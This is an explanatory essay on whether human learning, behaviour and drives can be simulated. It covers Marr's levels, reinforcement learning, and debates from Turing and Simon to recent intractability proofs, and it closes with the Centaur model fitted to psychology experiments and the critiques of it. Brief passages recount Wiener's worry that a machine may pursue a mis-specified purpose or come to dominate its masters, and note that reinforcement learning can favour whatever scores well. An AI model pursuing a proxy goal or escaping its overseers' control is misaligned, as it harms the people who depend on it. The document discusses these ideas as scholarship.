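# Can human learning and behaviour be simulated, and would human-like drives make machines dangerous?

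## What does it mean to simulate a person, and what is a drive?

Cognitive simulation uses computer programs to reproduce how people think, learn and act. It began in the 1950s, when some of the first researchers in artificial intelligence wrote programs meant to prove theorems the way a person would, and it now draws on psychology, machine learning and neuroscience. Some researchers simulate people to test theories of the mind. Others want stand-ins for human subjects, or hope to build machines with human abilities. People act out of hunger, curiosity and affection as well as calculation, so researchers also have to ask which human urges a faithful simulation would need and what a machine would do with them.

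### Behaviour, mental steps and brain mechanism

A person sits in front of two slot machines. Each pull pays one dollar or nothing, and each machine has its own fixed chance of paying, which the player does not know. The player has 200 pulls and wants to leave with as much money as possible. Pulling the machine that has paid better so far earns money now, while pulling the other gives information that may earn more later.

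A program could simulate this player in three senses. It could match the player's behaviour, choosing left and right in the same pattern, mistakes included. It could match the mental steps that lead to each choice. Or it could match the brain mechanism that carries out those steps, meaning the nerve cells and the synapses, or junctions, between them.

Here is one guess about the mental steps. The player keeps a running estimate of what each machine pays and corrects it after every pull:

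new estimate = old estimate + α × (payout − old estimate)

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.1 and the player's estimates are 0.90 for the left machine and 0.50 for the right. A pull on the left that pays nothing lowers its estimate to 0.81, which is still above 0.50, so the player stays on the left. A rival hypothesis is that the player keeps no estimates and simply repeats a choice that paid and switches after one that did not. As long as the left machine keeps paying, both programs pull left, and an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell which is running. When the left machine first fails to pay, the program that keeps estimates stays on the left and the other switches to the right.

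Some differences between programs never show up in their choices. A third program could store every past payout and, before each pull, compute a weighted average in which a machine's latest payout has weight α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on, with the remaining weight going to the starting estimate. This average always equals the running estimate, so the two programs make the same choices. To find out which program is closer to the human player, a psychologist would need other evidence, such as whether decisions slow down as the history gets longer.

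David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision, gave the standard way to sort these matters into three levels. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of what brain research could offer to AI safety, uses Marr's levels to classify projects that copy something from the brain. The computational level is the task, which here is to earn the most from two machines with unknown payout rates. The algorithmic level is the procedure and the representations it works on, such as the running estimates. The implementation level is the physical machinery. In the player, this may include cells that release the chemical dopamine when a payout is larger than expected, and plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses on which learning depends. A brain emulation, built from the measured structure and activity of a brain, would be a simulation at the implementation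 level.

Mental steps and brain mechanism correspond well to Marr's two lower levels, but behaviour fits the top, computational level less neatly. A computational account describes the problem a player faces and what would count as solving it, but real players depart from the ideal solution. A program that copies their choices must also copy these departures, and it may do so even if nobody has worked out what problem the players were solving. A program can therefore match behaviour without explaining it at any of the three levels.

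How detailed a simulation needs to be is a matter of judgement. Mineault and colleagues expect that detailed physical simulation of a whole brain is many years off and would waste much computation. They also think nobody can yet forecast which properties of the brain matter most for safety, so working only on the upper levels could miss something important. They recommend working on all three levels.

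### How programs learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that takes actions) receives a number, called the reward, after each action and adjusts its behaviour so that its rewards tend to rise. The rule that assigns rewards is the reward function. The slot machines are about the simplest case, with two actions and a reward equal to the payout. Most problems are harder because an action changes the situation the agent faces next, and the reward for a good chess move may come forty moves later. The agent therefore learns to estimate the total reward that will follow from a situation, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward and γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. It corrects these estimates much as the slot-machine player does, by a fraction of the difference between what it expected and what it got.

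A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that is trained on text. During training, the network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the one that did come next more probable. To write, the model picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. People wrote most of the training text, and much of it records what they wanted, feared and did, so a network that predicts it well has to learn patterns in human behaviour. Given a description of the slot-machine game and a list of one player's pulls, an LLM can simulate the player's behaviour by assigning a probability to "left" for the next pull. This does not show whether anything inside the network resembles the player's mental steps.

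Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, first with examples of good answers and then, usually, with reinforcement learning. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. A psychologist could instead fine-tune a model on the recorded choices of thousands of slot-machine players. Training on examples moves a model towards what people did, whereas reinforcement learning moves it towards whatever scores well, which may be something no person would do.

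### Drive, instinct, reward function and goal

Writers on this subject often treat these four terms as interchangeable. They are not, and hunger is a convenient case for showing why.

A drive is a built-in source of motivation that makes some states rewarding and others aversive. Hunger, for example, makes a meal pleasant and an empty stomach unpleasant. It is also a homeostatic drive, which means that it keeps a quantity near a set level and stops once that level is reached. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, the American psychologist and economist Simon (1967) described a simple model of such drives. Hunger rises with the hours since the last meal, and when it crosses a threshold, it interrupts whatever the person is doing. The threshold must be low enough to leave time to find food before the body's stores run out.

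An instinct is an unlearned tendency to respond to a kind of situation in a set way. A newborn turns its head towards a touch on the cheek and starts to suck, without any idea of food or plan to get it. Hunger doesn't determine an adult's response in this way. A hungry adult can cook, shop or beg, all of which are learned.

A goal is an outcome that someone is pursuing now, such as dinner at a particular restaurant before nine. In Simon's account the drive evokes the goal, and the goal then picks up conditions that have nothing to do with nutrition. His example is a gentleman who dresses for dinner and eats, with knife and fork, roast beef that he has come by legally. As far as the man's immediate planning goes, Simon remarks, one could as well call dining in a dinner jacket the goal. The goal ends with the meal, but the drive will be back tomorrow. (Earning the money for the meal would be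 an instrumental goal, one that a person pursues only because it helps with another.)

The reward function is part of the theory of learning. Suppose a programmer wants a simulated animal to get hungry and sets the reward equal to how much closer its energy store gets to a set level. An animal that is six units short and eats four receives a reward of 4. If it eats four more, it goes from two units short to two units over and receives nothing. If the programmer instead gave one point per bite, the animal would never have a reason to stop eating. Both rules make food rewarding, but only the first gives the animal a homeostatic drive.

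An observer also cannot infer an agent's drives directly from its reward function. The function may operate only during training. Engineers can then switch it off, and the agent will keep acting as it learned to, whether or not anything in it still corresponds to wanting food.

Drives include more than the body's needs. *Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems* (Gros, 2009) separates the primary needs for survival from emotional drives that lead people and animals to explore and socialise. Social drives are those directed at other people, such as compassion, attachment or the wish for approval.

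### The dispute since 1950

Motivation was part of the argument about thinking machines from the start. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested that instead of trying to program an adult mind, engineers should program a child's mind and educate it, partly through rewards and punishments. The builder would design the machine so that whatever it did shortly before a punishment became less likely to happen again, and whatever it did before a reward became more likely. Turing added that this did not presuppose any feelings in the machine. He had tried the method on a small "child machine" and did not consider the result a success. He also thought the machine would need another channel, such as a language in which the teacher could give orders, because rewards and punishments carry very little information.

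The American researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon took another approach. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025), a history of such programs, reports that they said Turing had not inspired them. Their General Problem Solver imitated human reasoning by means-ends analysis. It compared the present state of a problem with the desired one, looked for an operation that would reduce the difference, and set itself a subgoal if the operation did not yet apply. Newell and Simon wanted to model the mental steps people take. They held that a good theory of problem solving should predict the side-effects and difficulties of a person's problem solving as well as the answers. In the late 1950s, however, they had only qualitative observations of human solvers to compare their programs with.

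Ulric Neisser, an American cognitive psychologist, criticised this programme in the journal *Science* in 1963. He wrote that human thought has three features that no existing or planned program shared: it takes place within a cumulative process of growth, it begins in close association with emotions and never quite loses that association, and it occurs in people whose activities almost all serve several motives at once. *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, by the historian Hong (2004), describes a wider shift in that decade. As computers took on tasks thought to require intelligence, people began to see feeling as the essence of humanity. Neisser's criticism fits that pattern, but it was also technical, and Simon accepted it as a fair description of the programs of the time.

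Simon replied in 1967 that designers could supply what was missing. He pictured the mind as a processor that does roughly one thing at a time under a hierarchy of goals. It can serve many motives if it queues its goals, drops each one when the result is good enough or time runs out, and tests every action against several criteria at once. It also needs an interrupt, a process that detects loud noises, bodily needs or alarming memories and can push the current goal aside. Simon identified this interrupt with emotion. In his theory, people are more emotional in company than alone because other people are the least predictable part of their surroundings and so interrupt them the most.

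The interrupt is the better half of Simon's answer to Neisser. The weaker half is his claim that programs could already handle several motives, which he supported with chess programs that weighed the safety of their pieces against control of the centre. Those considerations all serve winning, but Neisser meant motives with no shared goal, as when a speaker wants to inform an audience and also to be loved by it. Simon also largely set aside bodily arousal and felt emotion, and left growth to another paper. Later researchers continued in his direction. *Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) derived emotions from the way one motive can disturb the processes started by another.

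Another dispute, three years before Neisser's article, was about control. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) cited as evidence an IBM checkers program that learned from its own games and, after 10 to 20 hours, could beat the man who had programmed it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), concluded that the builders of a fast machine must make sure its purpose is the one they really want, "not merely a colorful imitation of it". A bottle factory programmed for maximum output, for example, may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles. He also argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, recalling the clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters.

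Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, answered in *Science* four months later. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. To think otherwise, he argued, one must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines. He did not change his mind, and in later comments on Wiener's work he called the worry about automation an "obsession".

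Samuel's reply does not answer the example of the bottle factory, because the factory does its damage without a will. It does weaken the argument from slaves. A Greek slave had human drives before anyone bought him, and Wiener gave no reason to expect the same of a machine that was merely clever. But anyone who sets out to simulate a person completely has already accepted something close to the option in Samuel's dilemma that he thought absurd, that human action comes from a mechanism a machine could share. If that is right, a machine that shared enough of the mechanism would have as much of a will as the person does.

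Is enough known about human cognition to simulate how people learn and behave? Would machines with human-like drives, such as survival, curiosity, status and attachment, act on them harmfully? The questions are linked because a full simulation of a person would include the person's drives. A program that only predicts a player's pulls on a slot machine doesn't need greed or boredom, but a working copy of the player's brain would have to include them. Mineault and colleagues warn that a naive copy of the human brain would reproduce its weaknesses along with its strengths.

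## Must we understand the mind before we can simulate it?

A naive copy of a human brain would be a simulation that nobody understood. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether one is possible, and they argue mostly from general principles of physics and mathematics. A few of their arguments, if sound, would rule out simulating a person altogether. Others would show that the work takes too long or needs data that nobody can collect, and some would show only that today's methods can't guarantee success.

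### What physics allows

The most general argument that simulation is feasible grew out of the Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church put forward in 1936. It holds that a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, can compute anything a person can compute by following a mechanical procedure. The thesis concerns procedures rather than brains. In 1985 the British physicist David Deutsch proposed a physical version, which holds that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate any finite physical system.

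Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think that this principle has misled people. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, lay out the argument from it in three steps before attacking it:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes. In quantum mechanics, the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) takes a closed system from its state now to its state a time t later. H, the Hamiltonian, describes the energies and interactions of the parts, and ħ is a constant of nature.
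3. By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can carry out this evolution to any desired precision, so there is no barrier in principle to simulating a brain.

Few scientists would dispute the first step, but blood, hormones and signals from the sense organs constantly affect the brain, so the simulation would have to include a body and some surroundings. The second step doesn't explain where the data would come from. As Landgrebe and Smith point out, anyone applying the formula would need H and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and nobody can measure these. The third step rests on a conjecture about physics and sets no limit on the computing resources required. Writing down a general quantum state of just 300 two-state particles takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer would avoid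 the need to store all these numbers, but the measurements would still be impossible to obtain.

Nobody seriously plans to simulate a person particle by particle. A coarser description, perhaps of which neurons fire and how strong the synapses are, may well be good enough, but that is a claim about biology, and the argument from physics doesn't support it. The argument does show that simulation is possible in principle, if Deutsch's principle is true. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this is compatible with their thesis that nobody can obtain the models a simulation would need.

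They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one of the ways its history could go, and so could not forecast an open environment. This is true but matters little here, because a simulated person would not have to forecast the world any better than the original does.

### Copying and training without a theory

Copying a brain would take some understanding of it, though much less than explaining the mind would. A copyist can reproduce a manuscript in a language he cannot read, but he has to know which marks are letters and which are stains. Similarly, someone copying a brain would have to know which of its properties carry memories and habits.

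Training seems to require even less understanding. The developers of LLMs never wrote down the rules of English grammar for them. In 1989, George Cybenko and a group led by Kurt Hornik proved versions of the universal approximation theorem, which gives this approach mathematical support. For any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, however small, there is a neural network whose output stays within that margin of the function's value across the whole range. The network needs only a single layer of units between input and output. If a person's responses are such a function of their circumstances and history, some network would respond in almost the same way.

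The theorem guarantees only that the network exists. Landgrebe and Smith object that training on finitely many examples may never find it, and that the theorem assumes a fixed function over a bounded range, whereas people change and meet new situations. The objection is fair, and it moves the dispute from what a network can represent to what it can learn. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation* (2026), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy sorts well-known sceptical arguments by whether they imply that human-level language is uncomputable, computable but far too slow, impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, beyond what the network can represent, or not a computation at all. He finds that a surprisingly large number are about learning, including some that sound like stronger claims.

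### The intractability proof

One of these arguments includes a theorem. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) try to prove that it is infeasible to build a machine with human-like or human-level cognition, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, by learning from data. They accept that cognition is a form of computation and object on grounds of feasibility. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, n. For an input of size 100, n³ is a million steps, whereas 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰.

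The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who enjoys better conditions than any real one. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of situations paired with the behaviour people show in them. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She also knows that a suitable program exists within her memory limit. Her task is to find a program A such that

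Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation written as n binary digits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a human might show in s. If there are eight possible behaviours and two of them are human-like, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Ingenia faces a very low bar. Her program only has to do better than guessing by ε(n), a margin that may shrink as n grows, though no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. She also doesn't have to succeed every time she tries.

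Van Rooij and colleagues then bring in a second problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples (x, y), where x is a string of n binary digits and y is a single digit. The solver also has a promise that one of two things is true: either some small, fast program predicts y from x every time, or no program of that size predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must say which. This sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that it is intractable. The proof goes from there by contradiction:

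1. Suppose that a learning method M solves Ingenia's problem tractably.
2. Give M the samples from a case of Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as the human behaviour.
3. M returns a program. Test it on fresh samples, repeat the process enough times to make bad luck unlikely, and keep the program that scores best.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does. The answer will almost always be right, because M is bound to find something better than chance when a perfect program exists, and when none exists there is nothing to find.
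5. M would therefore make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So there is no such M.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", wrong about human behaviour in exponentially many situations even if it looks impressive in casual tests. They consider the real task at least as hard as the one facing their hypothetical engineer, Ingenia, because real engineers work under worse conditions.

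The error is in step 2, which changes the meaning of D, as Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. D is at first the distribution of human behaviour, but in step 2 it becomes any distribution that a computer can generate efficiently. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on arbitrary strings of digits, in which case there is no contradiction. If M has to cope with every such distribution, the proof is valid, but it shows only that some simple functions cannot be learned from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Cryptographic scrambling functions, for instance, cannot be learned this way, but no one has shown that human behaviour resembles their output.

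Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks machines already do. Every step still holds if we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. It would follow that no machine can feasibly learn to label them, yet neural networks have done so since 2012. Even sorting pictures into light and dark ones would be intractable. These tasks are learnable because they have structure and the learning method happens to suit it. Human behaviour is full of structure too. For instance, a record of people's chess moves has to reflect the rules of chess.

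A repaired proof would need a precise definition of human-like behaviour and an account of why no method could suit its structure. One could try to rescue the theorem by noting that people with pen and paper can carry out almost any algorithm, and that some algorithms cannot be learned from their results alone. Guerzhoy replies that a learner might manage these if it also saw the intermediate steps, and that withholding the steps makes the problem artificial. The reply appeared in 2026 in the journal that had published the theorem. It does not prove that human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy does not say that it does.

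Even a sound version of the theorem would show only that learning human behaviour from examples is impractical. It would not rule out scanning a brain, which provides a different source of information. Guerzhoy (2026) also argues against the broader claim that creating human-level minds is intractable by any physical process. A physical process produced people on Earth, so anyone who makes this claim must accept either that an exponentially unlikely event took place here or that P = NP. The second option contradicts a widely held assumption of complexity theory, roughly that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast solution.

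### Are minds too complex for mathematics?

Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that would run on a computer. Their argument does not depend on the number of steps in a computation. In their view, more computing power would not help without an adequate model to run.

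Their 2026 essay bases this on a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if the average over one long history equals the average over many separate histories. They take a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal chances. If four gamblers each start with $100 and each gets a different one of the four possible sequences of two rounds, one ends with $225, two with $90 and one with $36. The average is $110.25, a gain of 5% per round. But this average is a poor guide to what will happen to any one gambler, because someone who keeps playing and wins about half the rounds loses about 5% per round.

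They also argue that machine learning adjusts a program until its average error on past examples is small. Theory guarantees a small error on future examples only if they come from the same distribution as the past ones. People and their surroundings keep changing, so the guarantee does not hold.

That much is right, but a program can work without a guarantee. The gambling example doesn't help their case much either, since anyone can model that game in one line, even if it is non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the example does not carry over to real complex systems. Their argument therefore depends on the premise that such systems have no adequate models. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist Rapaport (2023) finds this close to true by definition, because the book more or less defines a complex system as one that nobody can model well enough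 to predict. The specialists it cites on complex systems say that these systems are algorithmic. Rapaport also notes that the book considers only known kinds of mathematics, which would make AGI impractical for now rather than impossible. This fits Smith's comment when the book came out, reported in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus.

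Rapaport accuses Landgrebe and Smith of asking for perfection, when human drivers and speakers often make mistakes. This may be a little unfair. According to the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), who reviewed their book, they call a model "adequate" if its predictions are accurate enough for the task at hand. How accurate the model must be then depends on the task. Even a woman's husband cannot predict her next sentence, but producing a sentence she might well have said is much easier, and for many purposes a simulation would need to do no more than that. Landgrebe and Smith also say that human brains cope with non-ergodic surroundings without preparation. If so, it is possible to cope with such surroundings without anyone first writing down a mathematical model of them.

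### Skill and the body

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, had attacked programs in Newell and Simon's tradition on other grounds in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The programs' designers assumed that a skilled person applies rules to facts, perhaps without noticing. Dreyfus answered that rules are mostly for beginners. A learner driver changes gear at a set speed, while an experienced one relies on tacit skill, responding to the sound of the engine and the feel of the road without being able to say how. Adding more rules wouldn't help, since each would need a further rule for when to apply it.

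If Dreyfus was right, programmers cannot write out human skill by hand. That is a serious objection to the research of the 1960s, but a neural network can be trained without anyone stating the rules. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart accepted this in 1988 but raised another objection. They argued that a network that learns from its own experience will draw the same lessons as a person only if it shares human needs, desires and emotions and has a body like ours. They made an exception for a network whose trainer specifies the associations, and an LLM trained on text that people wrote is perhaps close to that.

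Others consider the body central to learning. David Chapman, who worked on AI before turning to philosophy and cognitive science, took dancing as a model of intelligent activity because it has no goal and consists of interaction. He says in Nautilus' *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can't Dance* that human learning is always social and embodied. A program that reads about dancing doesn't learn the way an apprentice does, by joining in and being corrected.

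Steven Byrnes studies the safety of brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that would use the brain's principles of learning and motivation. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he answers the embodiment objection. He doubts that intelligence needs a whole literal body, and cites the acclaimed author and poet Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), who had quadriplegia all his life. If some aspect of having a body turns out to matter, he says, programmers can supply it with a virtual body, a real robot or simulated hormonal signals.

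Nolan's case shows that a person can become highly intelligent with very little control over movement. It does not show that a mind could do without a body, because Nolan could see and hear, got hungry, and lived among people who looked after him. The other half of the reply, that a program could include virtual hormones, is better, because nothing about a hormone obviously prevents a program from representing its level and effects. But the programmer would first have to know which hormones matter and what each does to learning and mood. The embodiment objection therefore adds to what a faithful simulation would have to include, but does not show that simulation is impossible.

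### Many mechanisms, one behaviour

Even if a program behaved just like a person in every test so far, that would not show that it works as the person does. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as the running estimate and the weighted average did at the slot machines. This problem is called underdetermination. Van Rooij and colleagues illustrate it with sorting. Several algorithms put a list in order, and brains, computers, water pipes or a group of people could each carry them out.

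Learning rules that always produce the same behaviour on one task may produce different behaviour on another. Imagine a game with a red button that opens the door to a garden and a blue one that opens the door to a cellar. The player collects the coins in the room, and the number of coins may change between rounds. One program stores how many coins each *button* last gave. Another stores which room each button opens and how many coins were last in each *room*. Both try each button once, then always press the one with the higher expected number of coins. As long as the only way to see a room is to press its button, the two programs store the same coin counts and make the same choices, so no number of rounds would show which program was playing.

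The two programs choose differently if the task changes. Suppose red last gave ten coins and blue last gave four, and before the next round the experimenter lets the player see through a window that the garden is empty. The first program learns nothing about its buttons from this, so it presses red. The second works out that red now leads to nothing, so it presses blue.

If a person presses blue, we can rule out the first program, but we can't conclude that the second is correct. A third program might store only button values and, after each look through the window, simulate a press and correct the value. It would also press blue. Experiments can rule out some programs this way, and measurements of timing or brain activity can rule out more, but others always remain.

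Anyone who only wants to simulate behaviour can do it without copying the brain, because the brain's way of producing that behaviour is only one of many. But a program that matched people for the wrong reasons may stop matching them when conditions change, as they did at the window, and we couldn't predict this from its past success.

Accurate predictions are also weak evidence for a theory of the mind when the model could have fitted almost any data. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, criticise Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, on these grounds. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. They argue that Centaur could learn to reproduce made-up data showing that pattern as readily as it learns real data, so its fit to the real data is weak evidence about how memory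 works.

Understanding the mind may even turn out to be harder than simulating it. In *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism*, Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023) argue that under certain conditions computational complexity could prevent anyone from explaining the mind in terms of its physical parts, even if the mind is nothing more than those parts. In *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, Ozkirli (2025) extends the argument to the search for links between brain measurements and behaviour. Such barriers would not by themselves stop an engineer from training a network on what people do, or from copying a brain that nobody could explain.

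## Can models trained on human data predict what people do?

Marcel Binz, a cognitive scientist at the research centre Helmholtz Munich, and 39 colleagues developed Centaur, the model that Orr and colleagues criticise. They trained it on the choices of some 60,000 people. Other researchers have built digital twins, which are language models given data about one person and told to answer as that person would. So far, predicting people's next choices in a familiar experiment has proved much easier than predicting how a particular person will answer a new question.

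### Building and scoring Centaur

Companies used to keep the code of their language models private, so Binz could use the models but not modify them, The New York Times (2025) reported. In 2023 Meta released Llama, which scientists could download and modify. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) started with Llama 3.1 70B, a later version with 70 billion adjustable numbers.

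The researchers gathered 160 experiments with public data and rewrote them by hand in plain English. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, starting with the instructions and then recording what the participant saw, which key they pressed and the result on each trial. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Many come from slot-machine games, and others come from gambles, memory tests or a game of predicting the weather from tarot cards. The team left Llama's original parameters unchanged and added a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training adjusted only the new parameters, and only to make the participants' responses more probable. It took about five days on one graphics processor.

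The score for a single choice is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply. The score is 0.22 if the model gave the chosen option 80%, and 1.61 if it gave it 20%. A model that gives each of two options 50% scores 0.69. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with Llama before fine-tuning and with models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment.

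| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Known game, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur's score in the first row is what a model would get by assigning a constant probability of 64% to each choice people made. The equivalent probability is 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments for which such a model was available.

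The comparison slightly favoured Centaur, though, because each specialised model had to use the same parameters for everyone. In a slot-machine game, the model would use the same learning rate for a player who stays with a machine after a bad result and one who switches at once. Centaur can adjust to such differences because its input text includes the participant's earlier choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists typically fit the specialised models to each participant separately.

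A test in the Centaur paper suggests that the model's predictions depend heavily on seeing a person's earlier choices. In two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between smaller payments now and larger ones later, Centaur had to predict each choice without seeing the earlier ones. It then did only about as well as the specialised models, and got roughly halfway to the best score possible given the estimated randomness in people's choices.

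### New stories and new games

Predicting how new people will behave in an experiment the model was trained on is a fairly easy test. For a harder one, Binz and colleagues used the two-step task, in which a player picks one of two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other one. On the planet, the player asks one of two aliens for treasure, and each alien's chance of giving it changes gradually. A player who finds treasure after an unusual flight has to decide whether to pick the same ship again or switch to the one that usually goes to that planet. Psychologists call the first strategy model-free and the second model-based. Psych-101 includes the spaceship game but not a version with magic carpets, and Centaur predicted players' choices well in both.

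The three-machine game is a bigger change, since Psych-101 has games with two machines and with more than three but none with exactly three. The specialised model did barely better here than guessing, which scores 1.10. This makes Centaur look somewhat better by comparison, because the specialised model had to use parameters from a two-machine game. There was no specialised model to compare for logical reasoning, which the team had deliberately kept out of the training data. Binz and colleagues also tried six other kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur predicted better than Llama in all six, though in one the difference could easily have been chance.

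Later work gives a better idea of how far this generalisation goes. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101. Size hardly mattered when the models predicted new participants in known experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur if they gave it enough adjustable numbers during fine-tuning. Every fine-tuned model beat the best model without fine-tuning on these experiments, but only three of the fourteen did so on eighteen experiments from outside Psych-101. Larger models were clearly better on those eighteen, and the improvement with size showed no sign of reaching a limit.

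So the method has learned a good deal about these 160 experiments and less, but still something, about people in general. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur on tasks it had not been trained on, taken from a successor dataset, Psych-201. Centaur predicted what people did better than Llama did, by 0.28 standard deviations on average.

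The Centaur paper contains one more test that people often misunderstand. In an earlier study, participants had tried to predict the moves of other players in four economic games. Some of the moves came from humans and others from an artificial agent with matched statistics. Binz and colleagues put Centaur in the participants' place. It was right about 64% of the human moves but only 35% of the artificial ones, and the human participants had shown the same pattern. News reports, including Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, have presented the 64% as Centaur's accuracy across experiments in general, but it comes from this one game. (That a constant probability of 64% also matches Centaur's average score is a coincidence.)

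The result is some evidence that Centaur, once trained, is tuned to human behaviour. It doesn't resolve the objection by Orr and colleagues that the same method could have fitted data no human would produce. To test that, someone would have to train a copy on the artificial agent's moves and see whether it learned them just as easily.

### Comparing Centaur with the brain

Binz and colleagues also asked whether Centaur had become more like a brain. They used recordings of 94 people playing the two-step game in an fMRI scanner, which tracks neural activity through changes in blood oxygen. They ran transcripts of the games through Centaur and recorded the network's internal activity before each choice and after each outcome. For each participant and brain region, they fitted a formula on two blocks of the scan to predict the region's activity from the network's, then tested it on the third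 block.

Centaur's internal activity predicted participants' brain activity better than Llama's did at every network depth Binz and colleagues examined. Both did much better than the variables of a standard cognitive model. The best-predicted region was the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants were pressing keys with their right hands. Binz and colleagues say this may just reflect how well Centaur predicts choices. A network that predicts which key someone will press should also predict something about activity in the part of the brain that controls the movement.

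A second comparison used five people who each read 1,000 short sentences. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between predicted and measured activity by 0.007, which was barely significant when the team pooled all layers of the network and not significant in any single layer. The team ran this comparison mainly to check that fine-tuning had done no damage. It had done none, but the result doesn't support a stronger claim.

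Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object to drawing any conclusions about mechanism from such correlations. A network and a brain that deal with the same task, stimuli and responses will have something in common even if they work quite differently. Da Pelo and colleagues report high correlations with the same scans from ordinary language models that had no training on the task, only retrieved information about it. This weakens the inference from a high correlation to a shared mechanism, though it is not a replication because they didn't use the models' internal activity.

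### Task or shortcut?

Some people tend to repeat their choices and others to alternate, and a model could exploit these patterns without using any information about the experiment. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat the specialised models even without being given the task. In other tasks, it fell behind them without the participant's past choices.

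In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) altered the transcripts of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the participants' key presses, or replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when only the key presses remained. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial cues. They also report that, on every task, Centaur predicted better with the original transcripts than with any altered version.

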